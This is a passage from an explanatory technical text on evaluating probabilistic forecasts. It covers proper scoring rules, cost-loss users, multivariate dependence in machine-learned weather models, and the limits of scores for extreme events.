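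The same construction can repair an improper score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) replaces the forecast with the report that would minimise the expected score if the forecast were true. Under the absolute error |p − y|, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The repaired score rounds every probability to 0 or 1 before applying the absolute error. It is proper but gives 20% and 40% the same score, and it equals twice the hindsight cost of a user with a ratio of one half.

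A modeller can also train directly on a decision loss, although the large groups of forecasts with equal scores make this difficult.

### When do users disagree about forecasts?

Two forecasters with equal Brier scores can be worth different amounts to particular users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example with two calibrated forecasters of an event that happens half the time. Forecaster A says 50% on two-thirds of occasions and is otherwise certain and correct. Forecaster B always says either 21% or 79%, equally often. Their average hindsight costs, as fractions of the loss at stake, are:

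| Forecaster | Brier score | User with ratio 0.25 | User with ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

The user with a ratio of 0.25 should choose A, and the user with a ratio of 0.5 should choose B.

A forecaster can even have a better Brier score than a constant forecast and still leave a user worse off than having no forecaster. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the event again happens half the time, and the forecaster always says 0 or 100% and is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. A user with a ratio of 0.1 who follows the constant forecast always protects and has an average hindsight cost of 0.05. Following the overconfident forecaster raises that cost to 0.10, mostly because on one occasion in ten the event happens after a forecast of 0%. Kleinberg and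 colleagues prove that every bounded proper score allows failures of this kind. The cause here is miscalibration, and relabelling the forecasts as 20% and 80% would bring the user's cost back to 0.05.

*Probability Contracts* (2026) measures the same effect with real forecasts from language models. Averaging two probabilities for the same event always gives an expected Brier score at least as good as picking one of them at random. But in 3 of 20 combinations of model configuration and cost ratio, averaging increased the user's loss.

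Ehm and colleagues find such disagreements by plotting each forecaster's average hindsight cost against the ratio r. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who used similar ones in 1977. The area under a forecaster's curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every cost-loss user, and therefore on every proper score. If the curves cross, some users should prefer one forecaster and some the other. With a finite set of test cases, you can tell whether the curves cross by comparing them only at and just beside the probabilities the forecasters issued.

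Clear winners can be rare. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 yes-or-no events, using artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every ratio in only 3 of the 45 pairs. The forecaster who was best over a wide range of ratios did worse than four others at ratios outside that range.

In a comparison of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters, professional forecasters did better than a statistical model at every ratio, but the advantage was statistically clear only at low ratios. At the Stateline wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, a model that used weather regimes and data from nearby sites forecast wind speed two hours ahead better than a simple time-series model did. Close to 90% of the 5,136 outcomes fell at or below each model's 90% quantiles, but the better model's quantiles averaged 9.2 m/s, compared with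 9.7 m/s for the simple model.

Medical researchers use a similar plot called a Brier curve. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), it also shows the ratios at which poor calibration is most harmful.

### Relative economic value

A hindsight cost does not tell users how much a forecast improves on having none. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, addressed this with relative economic value. It is the share of the possible saving that the forecast delivers:

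V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect).

Each E is a user's average expense, including protection and damage. The climate user knows only how often the event happens in the long run, so either always protects or never does. A value of 1 means the forecast is as useful as perfect foresight, and 0 means it is no better than the long-run frequency.

Suppose gales come on 10% of days, and a forecaster warns of 80% of them and also gives false warnings on 5% of the other days. Three users who follow every warning would have these expenses, as fractions of the loss at stake:

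| Ratio | Climate | Forecast | Perfect foresight | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.002 | −14% |
| 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 72% |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 35% |

ECMWF explains that, for a given event and forecast system, the value depends only on the user's ratio. The value is highest for users whose ratio equals the event's frequency. For them, it equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 75% here. The user with a ratio of 0.02 would do better to ignore the warnings and protect every day.

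Probability forecasts let each user choose when to act. If the probabilities are calibrated, a user who protects whenever the forecast exceeds their own ratio does at least as well, on average, as the climate user. Published values are often calculated as if each user had found the best probability threshold. A verification guide hosted by the Australian research centre CAWCR calls this the potential value and warns that the actual value can be lower if conditions change or if users chose their thresholds from too few past cases.

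Relative economic value is also connected to the Brier score. Summing the numerator and denominator of V separately over users with evenly spread ratios, then dividing the first sum by the second, gives the Brier skill score, the fractional improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the long-run frequency.

### Giving some thresholds more weight

If the evenly spread population is wrong for the purpose, the forecaster can change it. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) multiplies the squared gap at each threshold by a chosen weight w(x):

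twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Matheson and Winkler suggested such weights in 1976, according to *Weighted scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library. A common choice is a weight of 1 above a danger level t and 0 below it.

With this choice, the score is easy to compute by replacing every ensemble member and the outcome with max(x, t), then calculating the ordinary CRPS. For t = 20 m/s, the five wind speeds become 20, 20, 20, 20 and 26, and the outcome of 17 becomes 20. The average distance from the outcome is 1.2 and half the average distance between members is 0.96, so the twCRPS is 0.24. If the wind had reached 23 m/s, the score would have been 2.04.

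*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that any weighting corresponds to a transformation v(x) whose slope is w(x). The twCRPS is strictly proper only if v never gives two different outcomes the same value, so no interval of thresholds can have zero weight. The transformation max(x, t) doesn't meet this condition, because it gives winds of 10 and 19 m/s the same value. Even so, a forecast gets the best expected score only if it has the right probability of exceeding t and the right distribution above it.

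Weighting the outcomes instead of the thresholds would make the score improper. If the score counted only days with a gale, a forecaster who believed the five-member ensemble would get the best expected score by forecasting 26 m/s with certainty every day.

The transformation also shows that whether users are spread "evenly" depends on the unit of measurement. If we ignore the storm shutdown, computing the CRPS on a wind farm's power instead of on wind speed is the same as weighting each wind threshold by the slope of the power curve. All the weight then falls between 4 and 16 m/s, so the harbour master's threshold gets none.

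### Which errors do common scores penalise most?

An imperfect model has to make some errors, and the score used for training affects which ones. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow over forecasts that are too wide by the same factor. The log score usually does the opposite. For normal distributions with the right mean and a true standard deviation of 1, the excess scores are:

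| Forecast standard deviation | Excess CRPS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.32 |

Doubling a forecast's spread raises CRPS exactly twice as much as halving it, whatever the shape of the distribution. The probability errors are the same sizes in both forecasts, but in the wide one they extend over twice the range of thresholds, so they affect twice as many of the imagined users. The energy score also penalizes doubling the spread more than halving it.

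The result depends on measuring errors as ratios. Measured as differences, standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5 are equally far from a true value of 1, and the CRPS gives the wider forecast the better score. The log score has exceptions too. For Poisson distributions, a common model of counts, it penalises a rate that is too high more than one that is too low by the same factor.

The pattern appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. Retail sales forecasts from the M5 competition showed the same tendency. The researchers also tested 30 climate models' simulations of extreme summer temperatures, after correcting the mean at each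 location. Where a model's spread was too large, making it too small by the same factor improved the average excess CRPS for all 30 models. Where the spread was too small, making it too large by the same factor improved the average excess log score for all 30.

When a model has the wrong shape, the choice of training score can therefore change its spread. In the shop example, the normal distribution with the best CRPS had a standard deviation of 79, compared with 100 for the one with the best log score. Whether too narrow or too wide a spread is worse for a user depends on their threshold and ratio. If the outcome is normally distributed, it exceeds a danger level two standard deviations above the mean 2.3% of the time. Halving the forecast's spread lowers the forecast probability to almost zero, and a user with a ratio of 0.01 wrongly stays unprotected. Doubling the spread raises it to 16%,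 which does not harm that user but makes one with a ratio of 0.1 protect unnecessarily.

The CRPS also gives more weight to places where outcomes vary more. If forecasts for two sites have the same relative errors but outcomes at one site have twice the spread, that site contributes twice as much to the excess CRPS. The log score treats the two sites equally. Weighting thresholds by 1/x amounts to computing the CRPS on the logarithm of a positive quantity. This removes both the imbalance between sites and the preference for narrow forecasts, but it penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high by the same amount. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no choice of threshold weights treats both kinds of error evenly.

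Uncertainty about the future spread can be a reason to widen a forecast, even when it is scored by the CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the past spread exactly but expects the future spread to differ by an unknown factor, equally likely to be an increase or a decrease. If outcomes follow an exponential distribution, widening the forecast slightly improves the expected score under both the log score and the CRPS.

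## Do good forecasts at each place give good totals, maxima and combinations?

Training on the CRPS averaged over many sites suits users who each depend on one site. But a grid operator needs the total output of many wind farms, and a dam manager needs the total rain over a catchment. A forecast with the best possible averaged CRPS can still get such totals wrong, because the score is strictly proper for the marginal distribution at each site but not for the joint distribution across sites.

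### Two sites with the same scores

Suppose the outcome at each of two sites follows a standard normal distribution. Whether the two outcomes are independent or have a correlation of 0.8, forecasting a standard normal at each site gives an average CRPS of 0.564 per site, which is the lowest possible.

The variance of the sum is 2 + 2 × correlation. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.41 for independent sites and 1.90 for correlated ones, which changes the chance of a high total. Other combinations change too:

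| Event | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum above 3 | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Both sites above 2 | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| At least one site above 2 | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Sites more than 2 apart | 15.7% | 0.2% |

If a forecaster wrongly assumes that positively correlated sites are independent, the forecast probability will be too low for a high total and too high for a high maximum. Suppose a user can pay 3% of a possible loss to avoid it, and the loss occurs when the sum across sites exceeds 3. If the true correlation is 0.8, the probability of the loss is 5.7%, so the user should pay. Assuming independence gives a forecast of only 1.7%, so the user doesn't pay and has an expected regret of 2.7% of the loss, even though the forecast for each site is perfect.

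Some combinations need only the marginal forecasts for each site. The expected total is the sum of the expected values, and the expected number of sites above a threshold is the sum of each site's probability of exceeding it. Marginals are also enough for decisions whose losses add up over sites. For example, ten harbour masters can each decide about their own port without a joint distribution, but a rescue service that has two boats for all ten ports needs one.

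Weak correlations matter more as the number of sites grows. If the values at 100 sites are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 10. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of sites, the total's standard deviation rises to 33.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect in real data in *FaCoDiff*. Their model generates 100 joint samples of all the variables in a dataset. They shuffled the forecasts among these samples separately for each variable, which left every marginal forecast unchanged and broke only the links between variables. The CRPS of a scaled total became 24% worse on a dataset of 137 solar series and 4% worse on a weather dataset with 21 variables.

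### A model that learned dependence from marginal scores

Training on marginal scores can nevertheless produce good joint forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a global weather model from Google DeepMind. FGN is trained to minimize the fair CRPS of two-member ensembles, averaged over places, variables and altitudes. The paper compares FGN with GenCast, the company's earlier model, which explicitly learns the joint distribution of the next weather state. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map in many small steps.

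The comparison used 56-member ensembles from both models and weather from 2023. To test dependence, Alet and colleagues computed the CRPS of averages and maxima over regions from 120 to 3,828 km wide. They also tested two quantities that combine forecast variables: wind speed, which comes from the eastward and northward winds, and the difference in geopotential (roughly, height) between two pressure levels. FGN was better on all of them:

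| Quantity | FGN's average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Single variables at single places | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed at 10 metres | 4.8% |
| Geopotential difference, 300 to 500 hPa | 7.8% |

At short lead times, the advantage was 10.4% for wind speed and 15.6% for the geopotential difference, and it fell to 1–2% at long ones. FGN also predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately, and its track probabilities had a higher relative economic value for most users.

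Better forecasts at each place also improve forecasts of regional averages, so these gains are not all due to better dependence. FGN is also much larger, with four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, compared with 57 million in GenCast. Later in training, FGN forecasts up to eight steps ahead, feeding each forecast back in as input. Because the next step depends on the whole weather map, this stage can indirectly penalise maps with the wrong dependence.

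In a smaller test that removes most of these differences, Alet and colleagues trained a single FGN network with GenCast's size and time step, using only one-step forecasts. Its CRPS was still better than GenCast's on more than 90% of targets, by 2.7% on average, and it was generally better on the regional and combined quantities. Marginal training can therefore match or beat explicit joint training, at least in this design. But the test only compares the two models, so it does not establish that FGN's joint distribution is correct.

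Alet and colleagues suspect that the reason is how FGN uses random noise. Each forecast step has about 87 million output values, but all the randomness in one ensemble member's step comes from a single vector of 32 random numbers, which the network uses in the same way everywhere on the globe. The network therefore cannot add separate noise at each place, and the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to reproduce how places vary together.

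The two sites show how this could work. Suppose a model's only source of randomness is one standard normal number z, and its forecasts are proportional to z. To get both marginals right, it must forecast z at one site and either z or −z at the other. Forecasting z at both gives the sum a 6.7% chance of exceeding 3, close to the true 5.7% for correlated sites. Forecasting z and −z always gives a sum of zero. Both options have the same CRPS, so only the design of the network can favour the first. A network that applies the same calculations everywhere is likely to respond to z similarly at neighbouring sites with similar weather.

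Alet and colleagues say this offers intuition but no guarantee. A separate model for each location could minimise the CRPS and completely miss the dependence between locations. Too little randomness can also make locations too strongly correlated, just as the single number z gives a correlation of 1 instead of 0.8. Some FGN forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh, most visibly in humidity at high altitudes. Alet and colleagues think the small noise vector may be creating false local correlations and that a slightly larger one might help.

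Other modellers have tried different noise designs. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) makes river forecasts using one noise vector of 32 numbers for all places and lead times. *Vernier* (2026), a local weather model, combines 32 members whose noise has the same effect everywhere with 32 whose noise varies with the local weather. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a small noise vector is unnecessary if the loss also scores patterns of different sizes.

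### Scoring dependence directly

A modeller who does not want to rely on the network's design can change the loss. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, give two rules that cover most of the options. The first is to apply the same transformation T to the forecast and the outcome, then score the result:

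S_T(P, y) = S(T(P), T(y)).

If S is proper, so is S_T. For example, T could be the total rain over a river basin, the highest temperature in a region, or the fraction of sites above a danger level. The second rule is that a sum of proper scores with non-negative weights is also proper. A modeller who needs both local forecasts and a regional total could therefore use

loss = average CRPS over sites + λ × CRPS of the total,

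where λ is a positive weight. Only a forecast with the right marginals and the right distribution of the total reaches the lowest possible expected loss. The maximum could still be wrong, because different joint distributions can share the same marginals and the same distribution of the total. Units matter too. A total over 100 sites has larger errors than one site, so it can dominate the loss unless λ is small.

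**The energy score** is strictly proper for the joint distribution, so the modeller does not have to choose a particular combination. However, it changes only slightly when the dependence is wrong. Pic and colleagues cite studies in which it responded more to errors in the mean than to errors in dependence, and distinguished less well between forecasts as the number of variables grew.

The energy score uses straight-line distances. The squared distance between two forecasts is the sum of their squared differences at each site, and the average of that sum depends only on the marginals. The score uses the square root of the sum, and the average of a square root also depends on how much the sum fluctuates. Dependence between sites affects the score only through these fluctuations. With many sites and short-range correlations, they mostly average out, so dependence has little effect on the score.

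**The variogram score** concentrates on differences between pairs of sites:

VS(P, y) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)².

Here Xᵢ is the forecast at site i, yᵢ is the outcome, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair and p is a positive exponent, often 0.5 or 1. The score changes strongly with correlation but stays the same if the forecast is too high by the same amount everywhere, so it must be used with another score. Distant pairs often add more noise than information, so modellers usually give nearby pairs more weight. *STIPP*, the French Alps study, computes the score only within small groups of neighbouring stations.

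**Local energy scores** compare small groups of neighbouring sites instead of the whole map. Earlier work used square patches. ECMWF has tested a version for irregular grids, in which the distance around a place n is

dₙ(x, y) = √( average of (xⱼ − yⱼ)² over n and its neighbours j ).

The loss averages the resulting energy scores over all places. It is not strictly proper, because it can miss dependence between distant places. Suppose three sites in a row each have an outcome of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the middle site is independent of the other two. The total is 3 a quarter of the time if the outer sites always match, but never if they are always opposite. Neighbouring pairs have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a score based on those pairs has the same expected value whichever case is forecast. ECMWF's researchers therefore add a small multiple of the global energy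 score, which makes the combined loss strictly proper for each variable's map.

**Multi-scale losses** divide each map into large and small patterns and apply the CRPS to each. Write Dx for a smoothed version of the map x. The two-scale loss averages, over all places,

CRPS(Dx, Dy) + CRPS(x − Dx, y − Dy).

*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) illustrates the idea with sine waves whose starting points are random. At any one place, the distribution of heights is the same for long and short waves, so the ordinary CRPS cannot identify the right wavelength. In the paper's simulation, a three-scale loss identified it.

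The two-scale loss can also fail to penalize a wrong forecast. For two sites, it amounts to scoring their average and half their difference. If each site has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, a forecast with variances of 1.3 and 0.7 can still give both quantities their true distributions, so its expected loss is the same as that of the true forecast. Adding the ordinary CRPS to the loss fixes this.

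**Spectral losses** are similar but split the map into waves of different lengths. They can score only the size of each wave or both its size and position. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) combines a spectral CRPS with the ordinary CRPS on a regional grid with 2.5 km spacing.

The table compares several of these scores when the two sites have a correlation of 0.8 but the forecaster assumes they are independent. The variogram score uses p = 1.

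| Score | Correct forecast | Independent forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS over sites | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0% |
| CRPS of the total | 1.070 | 1.090 | 1.8% |
| Energy score | 0.843 | 0.868 | 2.9% |
| Two-scale CRPS | 0.714 | 0.764 | 7.1% |
| Variogram score | 0.145 | 0.534 | 268% |

The energy score penalizes ignoring the correlation about as much as getting both means wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation in the same direction. A larger percentage penalty does not make a score better for every purpose. The variogram score is so sensitive here because it measures only differences between the sites, which the correlation greatly reduces.

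With more variables, the score of the total can be much more sensitive to correlations than the general scores are. In one of the solar experiments by Li and colleagues, replacing independent noise with correlated noise improved the CRPS of the total by 20%, but the energy score by only 3.3% and the variogram score by 1.3%. In simulated data with changing correlations, their full model reduced the error in the forecast covariances by 38.5% compared with a version that used independent noise. The energy score improved by only 0.25%, and the CRPS of the total by 2.65%. A modeller who knows that users need a particular total should therefore score that total as well.

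### What happened when ECMWF changed the loss?

In 2025, Lang and colleagues trained two versions of ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble on the ordinary CRPS, then switched one to the two-scale loss. The two versions had almost identical CRPS results for 2019, but the one trained only on the ordinary CRPS produced too much small-scale variation, with unrealistic wiggles in smooth fields such as geopotential. The two-scale loss reduced this problem with little extra computation, although the smallest patterns still differed from the reanalysis.

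In a broader comparison, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (July 2026) trained three models that differed only in their training score. One used the CRPS, another the global energy score, and the third the local energy score plus 0.1 times the global one. The models had a resolution of about one degree and were tested with eight-member ensembles on weather from 2022. Outside the tropics, there was no noticeable difference in skill. In the tropics, the model trained on the combined score did best, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. The conclusions were the same whether the forecasts were evaluated with the CRPS or with either energy score.

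They then trained smaller models with twelve different losses and examined the forecasts' spectra, which describe how much variation occurs in patterns of each size. The ordinary CRPS and the global energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly. Every loss that explicitly treated different scales, whether with smoothing or waves, produced more realistic spectra.

The weights mattered at least as much as the type of score. Adding an unweighted spectral score helped less than using the multi-scale losses, which weighted scales differently. Once the researchers weighted the spectral score by wavelength and variable, its results looked very similar to those of the multi-scale losses. They set these weights roughly from the data, without tuning. Some of the losses overcorrected and left too little small-scale variation early in the forecast.

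These results support using multi-scale losses to make maps more realistic without losing skill at individual places. They are weaker evidence about totals and maxima, which the comparison did not score directly. A forecast with a realistic spectrum has the right amount of variation at each scale but can still put a storm in the wrong river basin. Lang and colleagues caution that larger models, longer training or higher resolution could change the results.

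The effect on users is likely to depend on the quantity they need. Correcting small-scale errors may hardly change a regional average, because the errors partly cancel there, but they do not cancel in a maximum or in the difference between neighbouring places. A centre choosing a loss for flood or wind power forecasts would therefore need to test the relevant totals and maxima as well as the spectra.

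### Totals and events over time

Dependence over time causes the same problem. Suppose that in each of the next 24 hours, a machine has a 5% chance of exceeding its vibration limit. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the machine exceeds the limit either in all 24 hours or in none, the chance is 5%. The hourly forecasts are the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of hours above the limit, which is 1.2.

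A trajectory ensemble solves this by giving complete possible futures instead of a separate distribution for each hour. To estimate the chance of an exceedance, the user counts the trajectories that cross the limit at least once. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, examine which of six common tasks require such trajectories:

| Task | Example | Are separate distributions for each time enough? |
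|---|---|---|
| Range at each time | Furnace temperature each minute | Yes |
| Range that holds throughout | River discharge over a week | No, except for conservative ranges |
| Probability of an event over the period | Five-day investment loss above 5% | No |
| First crossing or duration | When vibration exceeds a limit | No |
| Total over a period | Demand during a holiday week | Only for the expected total |
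| Realistic scenarios | Passenger loads on a metro | No |

Whenever a forecast covers two or more times with continuous distributions, different joint distributions can have the same marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path. More accurate hourly forecasts therefore cannot determine these probabilities without information about the dependence between hours.

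Many forecasting models do not show how values at different times depend on each other. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which are general forecasters trained on many kinds of data, and found that two-thirds produced only single values or a standard distribution for each time. Chronos, one of the best-known models, originally generated trajectories, but its successors, ChronosBolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles. Their developers report that they are more accurate and much faster, which suits users who only need forecasts for each time separately. Users who need totals or the time a threshold is crossed must now model the dependence themselves.

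Forecasters can combine the hourly forecasts with a copula, a function that joins marginal distributions into a joint distribution. A simpler method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the dependence between hours from past observations. The forecaster draws the same number of values for each hour and picks that many past periods. If the first past period had the highest wind of the chosen periods in hour one and the second highest in hour two, the first trajectory gets the highest forecast value in hour one and the second highest in hour two. This leaves each hour's distribution unchanged but makes the combinations across hours follow the past pattern. That pattern may not suit the current weather. For rain, many past values are tied at zero, so much of the ordering is random.

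In STIPP, training on marginal scores was a less reliable way to learn dependence than FGN's results might suggest. STIPP forecasts temperature, humidity, wind and rain at 122 Alpine stations for each of the next 42 hours. Like FGN, it uses a vector of 32 random numbers. STIPP compares a version trained on the CRPS at each hour with one trained on the energy score of the whole 42-hour series for each station and variable. The two had almost the same CRPS, but forecasts from the CRPS-trained version varied too little from hour to hour. In an example for rain at Zermatt, its ensemble members formed smooth, ordered curves that looked more like quantiles than possible weather.

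Such curves can mislead anyone who needs a total. If the wettest member is the wettest in every hour, the total has the widest spread the hourly distributions allow. With a standard deviation of 1 mm in each of 24 hours, the daily total would have a standard deviation of 24 mm, compared with 4.9 mm if the hours were independent.

The researchers suggest that FGN may avoid this problem because it forecasts one step at a time and uses each step as input for the next. STIPP produces all 42 hours together, so its design imposes less order on them. Training on the energy score made the series more realistic and slightly improved the energy score across stations, but wind and rain still varied too little over short periods. The researchers doubt that the energy score would work well for much longer series and recommend deciding case by case which variables to score together.

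## What do general scores miss about extremes?

The CRPS averaged over sites does not measure dependence between sites. It gives rare events so little weight that a forecast can be badly wrong about them and still score almost perfectly.

Suppose the true chance of exceeding any wind speed between 30 and 35 m/s is 0.001, and a forecast puts it at 0.01. The forecast makes a violent storm look ten times too likely. Yet this error raises the expected CRPS by only

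(0.01 − 0.001)² × 5 = 0.0004 m/s.

For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, shifting the whole distribution by less than 0.1 m/s costs as much.

The penalty is the same if the true chance is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001, but this mistake is more dangerous. A crane operator who can spend €50,000 to prevent €10 million of damage should do so when the true chance is 0.01, because the expected damage is €100,000. Using the forecast, the operator calculates an expected damage of only €10,000, does nothing, and has a regret of €50,000.

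The CRPS squares the difference between two probabilities, and the difference between two small probabilities is small even when one is ten times the other. The log score depends on their ratio instead. It penalises the crane operator's forecast at least as much as a 0.8 m/s shift in the normal forecast.

Rainfall forecasts show the same imbalance. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) split the CRPS of six-hour rainfall forecasts for the United States by threshold. Ordinary amounts accounted for most of the average score, and the researchers used a logarithmic scale to show the differences above 30 mm.

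Errors like the crane operator's are also hard to detect from scores. If the true chance is 0.01, the expected gap in average Brier score between forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,000 independent days. Counting events can reveal the error sooner, because five storms in 500 days would be very unlikely if the chance were 0.001.

### Can an average score certify the tail?

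The threshold-weighted CRPS removes the ordinary thresholds from the score, but a forecast that scores well on it can still have the wrong tail. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) prove that a forecast can get arbitrarily close to the best expected weighted CRPS without being tail equivalent to the true distribution. Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper limit and the ratio of their exceedance probabilities converges to a positive constant as the threshold approaches that limit.

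They also show that very different errors can get the same score. In one of their examples, outcomes have a moderately heavy tail, and each forecast raises every true exceedance probability to a fixed power. Squaring the probabilities turns a true chance of 1% into 0.01%, while raising them to the power 0.61 turns it into about 6%. By their formula, both forecasts have an expected CRPS of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. Both score worse than the true distribution, but the score doesn't distinguish the forecast that understates the danger from the one that overstates it.

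Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extend the result to every proper score with finite expected values. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. The forecast M mixes them, with a small weight λ on H:

M = (1 − λ)G + λH.

If outcomes really followed M, no forecast could have a better expected score than M itself, so

(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, H).

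Since S(M, H) is at least S(H, H), rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The last bracket does not depend on λ, so the excess score of M goes to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, H eventually dominates the tail of M.

For example, let G be an exponential distribution with mean 1, let H assign probability 1/(1 + x)² to values above x, and set λ to 0.001. The excess CRPS of M is about 0.00000003, while the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.5. The forecast probability of exceeding ten times the mean is 18% too high. For twenty times the mean, it is about 1,100 times the true probability, and the ratio keeps growing at higher thresholds.

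The same problem affects single numbers that describe a tail, such as the largest possible outcome or the rate at which a heavy tail falls off. In a mixture of two distributions, the more extreme one determines each of these numbers. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no score for such a number has its lowest expected value only at the right answer. The same is true of the variance, but a forecaster can calculate it from the mean and the mean square, which can both be scored. Under mild conditions, no finite list of such quantities is enough to calculate the tail numbers. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem either.

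These results are consistent with strict propriety, which guarantees a correct tail only if the forecast achieves the lowest possible expected score. A forecast with a nearly perfect score can still be badly wrong in the far tail.

Despite these results, forecasters can still score the chance of exceeding a fixed danger level. As the excess Brier score for that event approaches zero, the forecast probability approaches the true one. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and that these are easier to score than properties of the limiting tail. The theorems show that bad forecasts with good scores exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

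### Why not score only the extreme cases?

The public often judges forecasts of extremes by those issued before an extreme event occurred. For example, after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted them in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

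*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains why this approach rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, each outcome is normally distributed around a signal μ with a variance of 2/3, and μ varies around zero with a variance of 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

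| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | twCRPS above the same threshold, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best over the highest 5% of outcomes, because that subset leaves out its false alarms. The log score shows the same reversal. A forecaster judged only on extreme outcomes must therefore choose between being honest and scoring well, which Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. The dilemma is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When μ explains almost all of the variation, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme cases too.

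Giving extreme cases extra weight, instead of discarding the others, causes the same kind of problem. Let g be the true density, S₀ a strictly proper score and w(y) a weight that depends on the outcome. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = W ∫ S₀(F, y) g_w(y) dy,

where W = ∫ w(z)g(z) dz and

g_w(y) = w(y)g(y) / W.

The constant W does not depend on the forecast. The rest is the ordinary expected score when outcomes have density g_w, so the best forecast is g_w instead of g. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by exaggerating each outcome's probability in proportion to its weight.

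If a score counts gale days ten times as much as other days, a forecaster who believes the chance of a gale is 20% gets the best expected score by announcing 2/(2 + 0.8), or 71%. A forecaster who believes it is 1% does best by announcing 9%. Including every gale ten times in the training data inflates a model's probabilities in the same way, so the modeller would have to correct them afterwards.

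The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS) avoids this because it weights thresholds chosen in advance and scores every case. A forecast that gives too much probability to winds above 20 m/s is therefore penalized on calm days. In the simulation, the twCRPS ranks the perfect forecaster first again, but only by 0.018 to 0.019, so detecting the difference would take many cases.

Weighting also does not necessarily make it easier to tell which forecast is right. Lerch and colleagues generated outcomes from a normal distribution, then compared that distribution as a forecast with a heavier-tailed one that had the same mean and variance. Tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on ordinary ones, and for thresholds far in the tail, the ordinary log score was much better at identifying the true distribution. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, a theorem by Neyman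 and Pearson shows that the most powerful test uses the ratio of their likelihoods, whose logarithm is the difference in their log scores. Weighted scores discard the part of this evidence that comes from cases outside the tail.

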